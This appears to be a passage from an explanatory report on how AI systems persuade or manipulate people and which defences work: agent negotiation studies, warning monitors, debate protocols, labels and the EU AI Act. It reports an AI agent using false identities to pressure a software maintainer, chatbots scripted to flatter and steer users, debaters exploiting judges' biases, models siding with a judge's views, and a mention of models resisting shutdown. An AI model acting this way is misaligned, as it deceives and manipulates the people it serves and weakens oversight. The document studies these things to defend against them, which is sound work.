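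Buyers with weaker agents paid about 1% to 2% more than the baseline, while sellers with weaker agents received about 7% to 14% less. The percentage drop in a seller's profit could be much larger. If an item costs a shop $80 and normally sells for $100, a 10% lower price halves the profit.

Some of the losses resemble those of human buyers. Several weaker buying agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid it. The seller's agent then used that number as an anchor, and some buyers accepted a price above the listed retail price. More generally, agents with larger budgets bargained less hard. An owner who gives her agent a generous budget for convenience may therefore pay more without knowing why.

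All the models are now old, and newer ones may not give away their budgets so easily. The gap between a strong agent and a weak one could still persist, because sellers can upgrade too. Zhu and colleagues' simulation had no human owners, so it couldn't test whether an owner would notice the loss.

### Owners who didn't notice

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents acted for real people. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they wanted to buy, then gave each employee an agent with $100 to spend. The agents negotiated with each other, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. In the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

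The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Employees didn't know about this difference until the end.

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price per deal. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. One employee's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

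The owners apparently didn't notice the imbalance. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight owners had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing both sets of results, 17 preferred those from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. That split could easily be due to chance, but the group was too small to rule out a real preference.

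Owners couldn't make up the difference with better instructions either. Those who told their agents to bargain hard did not get clearly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

The company sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the more capable one is worth having. The participants were colleagues trading with each other for small sums, and some asked their agents to be nice. Strangers with more at stake might look more closely at the prices, but they would be less likely to see what another agent could have got for them.

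Of the evidence from outside laboratory studies of persuasion, this comes closest to measuring a difference in power. One party got better terms because it had the stronger agent, and the losing party had handed over the whole decision. No one had to exploit the owners' biases or tell them anything false. But the disadvantage was assigned at random and lasted a week. It would persist if wealthier people and large companies always had the stronger agents, and if the others saw no reason to switch because their deals looked fair.

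### The maintainer who rejected the code

Nobody in Project Deal could stop a bad deal before an agent agreed to it. But a person made the final decision in a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. An AI agent under test used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept code. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into a program, rejected the code.

This kind of review can work even if the reviewer doesn't see through the false identities, because a maintainer can read and test the code whoever sends it, and loses little by refusing it. The agent may have known a great deal about programming and persuasion, but it still needed the maintainer's consent, and its attempt to influence this one decision failed. We can't tell from one refusal how often other maintainers would give in, especially those who are tired, unpaid and short of time.

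Pressure on a reviewer can succeed, as it did with XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. Investigators attribute that case to people, not to an AI system. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements, while other accounts, probably also false, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should accept help. The maintainer gradually gave Jia Tan control over new versions. Jia Tan then no longer needed a reviewer's approval, and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden way into other people's computers. An engineer discovered it a few weeks later, after noticing that logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

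## Which defences work against strategies nobody has seen before?

The engineer who exposed the XZ Utils attack started from one of its effects, so he didn't need to know how the attackers had won the maintainer's trust. A defence that starts from effects can work against a strategy that nobody has described. Defences that rely on a list of known tactics can't help until somebody has added the new tactic.

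| Defence | What people must know for it to work |
|---|---|
| Teaching people to recognise tactics | What the tactics look like |
| Software that flags manipulative messages | What the tactics look like |
| A public registry of techniques | That somebody has used the technique, and how |
| Checking claims independently | Where to find evidence the other party doesn't control |
| Delaying the decision | Which decisions can wait |
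| Limits on message speed and length | That the system persuades through volume |
| A second AI adviser | That it gains from exposing the first one's errors |
| A duty of loyalty | Whose interests the adviser is supposed to serve |

### Teaching tactics in advance

People normally learn how persuasion works over years of dealing with persuaders. *Prebunking* is meant to speed this up by showing people tactics before they encounter them. In the online game Bad News, for example, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation. Afterwards, they rate tweets that use common misinformation techniques as less reliable than before.

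*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which this kind of training helped people tell reliable information from unreliable without making them distrust everything. But it also cites five studies in which people who learnt about emotional manipulation got better at spotting it, but improved at judging what was true only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

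Most of this research used posts and articles, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested prebunking in conversation, along with software that warns people as they chat. They had 150 American participants use a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and research a presentation on social media. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages each followed a script for one of five tactics: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user hadn't raised, and encouraging something harmful. In one message, it warmly praised a hotel but gave a single plain sentence to a cheaper rival with higher ratings. After each scripted message, participants could choose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

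There were five groups of 30 participants. One got no help, and two read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand. In the other two, a second program monitored the conversation. When it detected one of the tactics, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the participant to think about the exchange.

| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered choices that followed the chatbot |
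|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example of a tactic | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings that participants could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged none of the manipulative messages, and the differences in flagging between the groups could be due to chance. Only the dismissible warnings clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. For example, 13% of those who got these warnings chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who got no help. The briefings may have worked too, but groups of 30 are too small to show it.

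Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that people can resist manipulation without recognising it. But flagging rates in the warning groups may instead have been low because people saw no point in flagging a message the dog had just barked at.

It is also unclear whether the warnings helped people tell good advice from bad. The monitoring program raised about 13 warnings per person in the successful group, and about four of those were for messages scripted as honest. The compliance figures cover only the steered choices, so they do not rule out that participants became less willing to follow any suggestion.

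The monitor's instructions defined the same five tactics that the chatbot used. The monitor might well have missed a sixth, just as the commercial filter prepared for other scams missed the romance scam. Unlike a briefing, a monitor can protect every user at once through a single software update. But whoever runs it could use the warnings to steer people, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues want outsiders to audit monitors and the software to run on the user's own device.

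### A registry of manipulation techniques

In an opinion piece for the newspaper *De Standaard*, Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Klein, a co-founder of the organisation Public AI, propose a shared registry of known manipulation techniques. It would be modelled on the databases in which security researchers record software flaws. They also suggest testing AI models for flattery and persuasive power before wide release.

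They acknowledge that the comparison with software has limits. Software has an intended function, so engineers can tell when an attack has made it misbehave, but it is much less clear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. Software also has owners who will pay to protect it. And cyberattacks are usually discovered eventually, while someone whose beliefs have shifted may never notice.

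Engineers can also fix a software flaw once and send the fix to every computer, whereas people have to learn about each tactic. The briefing experiment suggests that a short lesson may do little. The Go experiments are more encouraging, because even a novice could learn to defend against variants of the ring attack.

A registry can't protect the first people to meet a tactic, but it can reduce how many others meet it unprepared. Researchers could also add tactics before they harm anyone, by searching for weaknesses in simulated people, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. Publishing the results would also help attackers, so the registry's operators might have to withhold some details until a defence existed.

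### Checking, waiting and loyalty

Checking a chatbot's recommendation against independent sources works whatever tactic the chatbot used, and delay gives a buyer time to check. European consumer law lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so a buyer doesn't have to recognise or prove manipulation.

Delay helps less if she spends the two weeks talking to the same chatbot, or if the product's faults appear only after the two weeks are over. Limits on message speed and length removed the AI systems' lead over coached debaters. Such limits should weaken any strategy that depends on the volume of text, but they wouldn't stop a chatbot from opening with a high price.

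Legal scholars including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed that companies holding people's data should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Under a duty of loyalty, a company could not use its chatbot to steer users against their interests, whatever technique it used. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from what harms users.

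Disloyalty is also hard to detect. American estate agents generally owe their clients a duty of loyalty already, yet they got higher prices for their own homes than for their clients'. A client who can't tell that she sold too early won't know to complain.

### How a judge who knows less might reach the truth

A second AI adviser could detect a strategy that the user can't. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI safety via debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems, each trained to win, argue for opposing answers and a person judges which has won. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, the judge doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar tactic, because the opponent has the ability and the incentive to expose it.

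Suppose two advisers disagree about how much a washing machine will cost to run over ten years, and the customer can't check 120 monthly estimates. She asks each adviser for the total after five years. If the totals differ, she looks for the error in the first five years, and if they agree, she looks in the last five. She keeps halving the period in dispute:

120 → 60 → 30 → 15 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After at most seven questions, the advisers disagree about a single month's figure, which she can check against the machine's energy label and her electricity price. If one adviser is honest, this procedure will find a false figure in the other's estimate. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so 20 would be enough for a calculation with a million steps.

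Few disputes can be divided this neatly. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater could then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge must also be able to settle the final point correctly, and a debater might find it easier to influence the judge than to win the argument.

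### Debate with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' errors in an earlier consultancy experiment arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

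Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both methods on claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The advisers, all based on GPT-4o, could cite reference sources. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which judges were right before and after hearing from the advisers.

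| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups, but among sceptics its advantage over a single adviser could be due to chance. Debate most helped people who started out right. A single adviser led judges with mainstream views from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

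This protection has a cost when the adviser is reliable. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges ended up right in about 84% of the sessions in which the single adviser argued for the truth, and 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If it argues for the truth with probability *q*, then

accuracy = 84% × *q* + 37% × (1 − *q*)

This exceeds the 70% for debate once *q* is above about 0.7. A user whose adviser is right nine times out of ten would therefore do better without an opponent assigned to contradict it. Debate makes more sense when the user has good reason to doubt the adviser, or when being misled would do serious harm.

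In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

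The rise is encouraging, but guessing would give 50% accuracy. The debate group also started lower, and judging from the percentages, it had only about 92 judges and the other group about 80, so the gap between the final scores could be due to chance. A vote among several judges, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

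Using another AI system as the judge is less promising. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges may also accept wrong answers too readily. In 14 of 20 comparisons in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer.

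### When a debater exploits the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), AI systems debated four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used anchoring, logical fallacies, professional jargon or extra length. These tactics shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any one tactic.

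Afterwards, 30% of the judges correctly said which side had used a biased style, and only 11% identified the tactic. Those who identified the side had chosen it less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%). Overall, judges picked the side that had used the biased style only about half the time, although there were only two sides and judges earned a bonus for being right.

However, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the jargon or point out the fallacy. Debate is supposed to work partly because opponents can do this. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They therefore used familiar tactics and tested them on AI substitutes for people before showing them to human judges.

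Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story, so the two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier. Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited things like motive. Asking judges to focus on physical evidence might help even against an unknown tactic, though this comparison doesn't show that it would.

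A user who consults two ordinary chatbots doesn't get a debate, because nobody has assigned them opposing sides. Both might choose to tell her what she wants to hear. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked models which side they would rather argue before a judge whose description conflicted with the models' earlier answers. The models tended to pick the judge's side.

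### Why labels change so little

Labelling a message as AI-made also requires no list of tactics. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

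On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by only 0.1 points between readers who saw the AI label and readers who saw no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the label's failure wasn't due to people ignoring it.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers find credible no matter who wrote the message. The word "expert" in the label may also have offset some distrust. In any case, a reader can know who wrote a message without knowing what the author wants or whether the claims are true.

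Labels seem to work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling AI-made images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph serves as evidence that something happened and loses that value if a machine made it, whereas an argument for paying student athletes can be just as good whoever wrote it.

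Findings on text differ. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. Gallegos and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024, and people's attitudes to AI may have changed since.

A label stating the speaker's aim should be more useful, but it may not be enough either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. Adding "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect.

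### Teaching people what the machine knows

Another approach is to reduce the knowledge asymmetry. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learnt superhuman chess by playing against itself. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in the program's neural network, although it wasn't trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that humans didn't have.

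They worked in four steps:

1. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected.
2. They checked whether a weaker version of the program could learn each pattern from example positions, and dropped those it couldn't learn.
3. They compared the remaining patterns with human games and kept the ones that human play didn't account for.
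4. They gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and then tested them on new positions.

All four grandmasters improved, which shows that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts even if nobody knew beforehand what to look for. But because all four were taught the concepts, the experiment can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice.

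The method would be difficult to use in other fields. AlphaZero's victories show that its judgement of a position is usually sound, but nobody can check an AI system's account of the causes of a war in the same way. AlphaZero also had nothing to gain from misleading the people who studied it. The researchers needed access to the network's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Their pupils were also among the best chess players in the world.

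Even if the method worked everywhere, most users would not want to learn everything their adviser knows. The method might be more useful for training inspectors. If developers could extract what a model has learnt about persuading people, they might find a new tactic before anyone used it and add it to a registry. Schut and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this is possible, because human conversation has no equivalent of a won game against which to check each concept.

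### What Article 5 forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation without listing the techniques. The first prohibition in its Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, covers an AI system if four things are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
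3. Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if they distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

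The law could in principle cover a technique that nobody has recognised. According to the Act's preamble, a technique can count as harmful manipulation whether people are unaware of it or notice it but can't resist it, even if the company did not intend the harm. Ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation under the preamble.

Proving a violation would be harder. Suppose 30% of people who talk to a neutral chatbot make a ruinous investment, compared with 50% of those who talk to a company's chatbot. A regulator with thousands of records could establish that difference without knowing what caused it, which would help with the second and third tests. An individual customer could not use the same figures to show that the chatbot probably changed her decision, because about 30 of every 50 customers who invested would have done so anyway.

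When a technique is unrecognised, the first test is the regulator's main obstacle. A chatbot that gave honest but mistaken reasons could produce the same 20-point difference, so the regulator would have to show that the method was manipulative or deceptive. Written instructions to pursue a hidden aim, like those in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, would be strong evidence. But the European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system can also learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. In that case there may be no such instructions, and the regulator would need to find evidence in the chatbot's behaviour, such as a pattern of worse advice to users who seem unlikely to check it.

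The harm test may also exclude many small losses. A laptop buyer who spends $500 too much has probably not suffered significant harm, although a million such buyers would lose $500 million between them. The Act mentions harm to groups, but it is unclear whether adding up small losses would meet the test.

### Testing for effects before release

A developer can measure a model's effects on people before harm occurs. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. The framework sets *critical capability levels*, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the new category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially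 change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

This definition depends on how much people change, so an unfamiliar strategy would count as much as a familiar one. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory. It tests its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, with evaluations based on those in its 2026 study of manipulation.

Google DeepMind decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the version published in April 2026, calls the update an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

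Such tests also have limits. An hour-long experiment will miss a strategy that takes months. And because success at manipulating people in one area did not predict success in another, a good result for financial advice is weak evidence about health advice. The testers don't need a list of tactics, but they still need a list of situations in which someone might use them, and that list can have gaps, just as psychologists' list of biases can.
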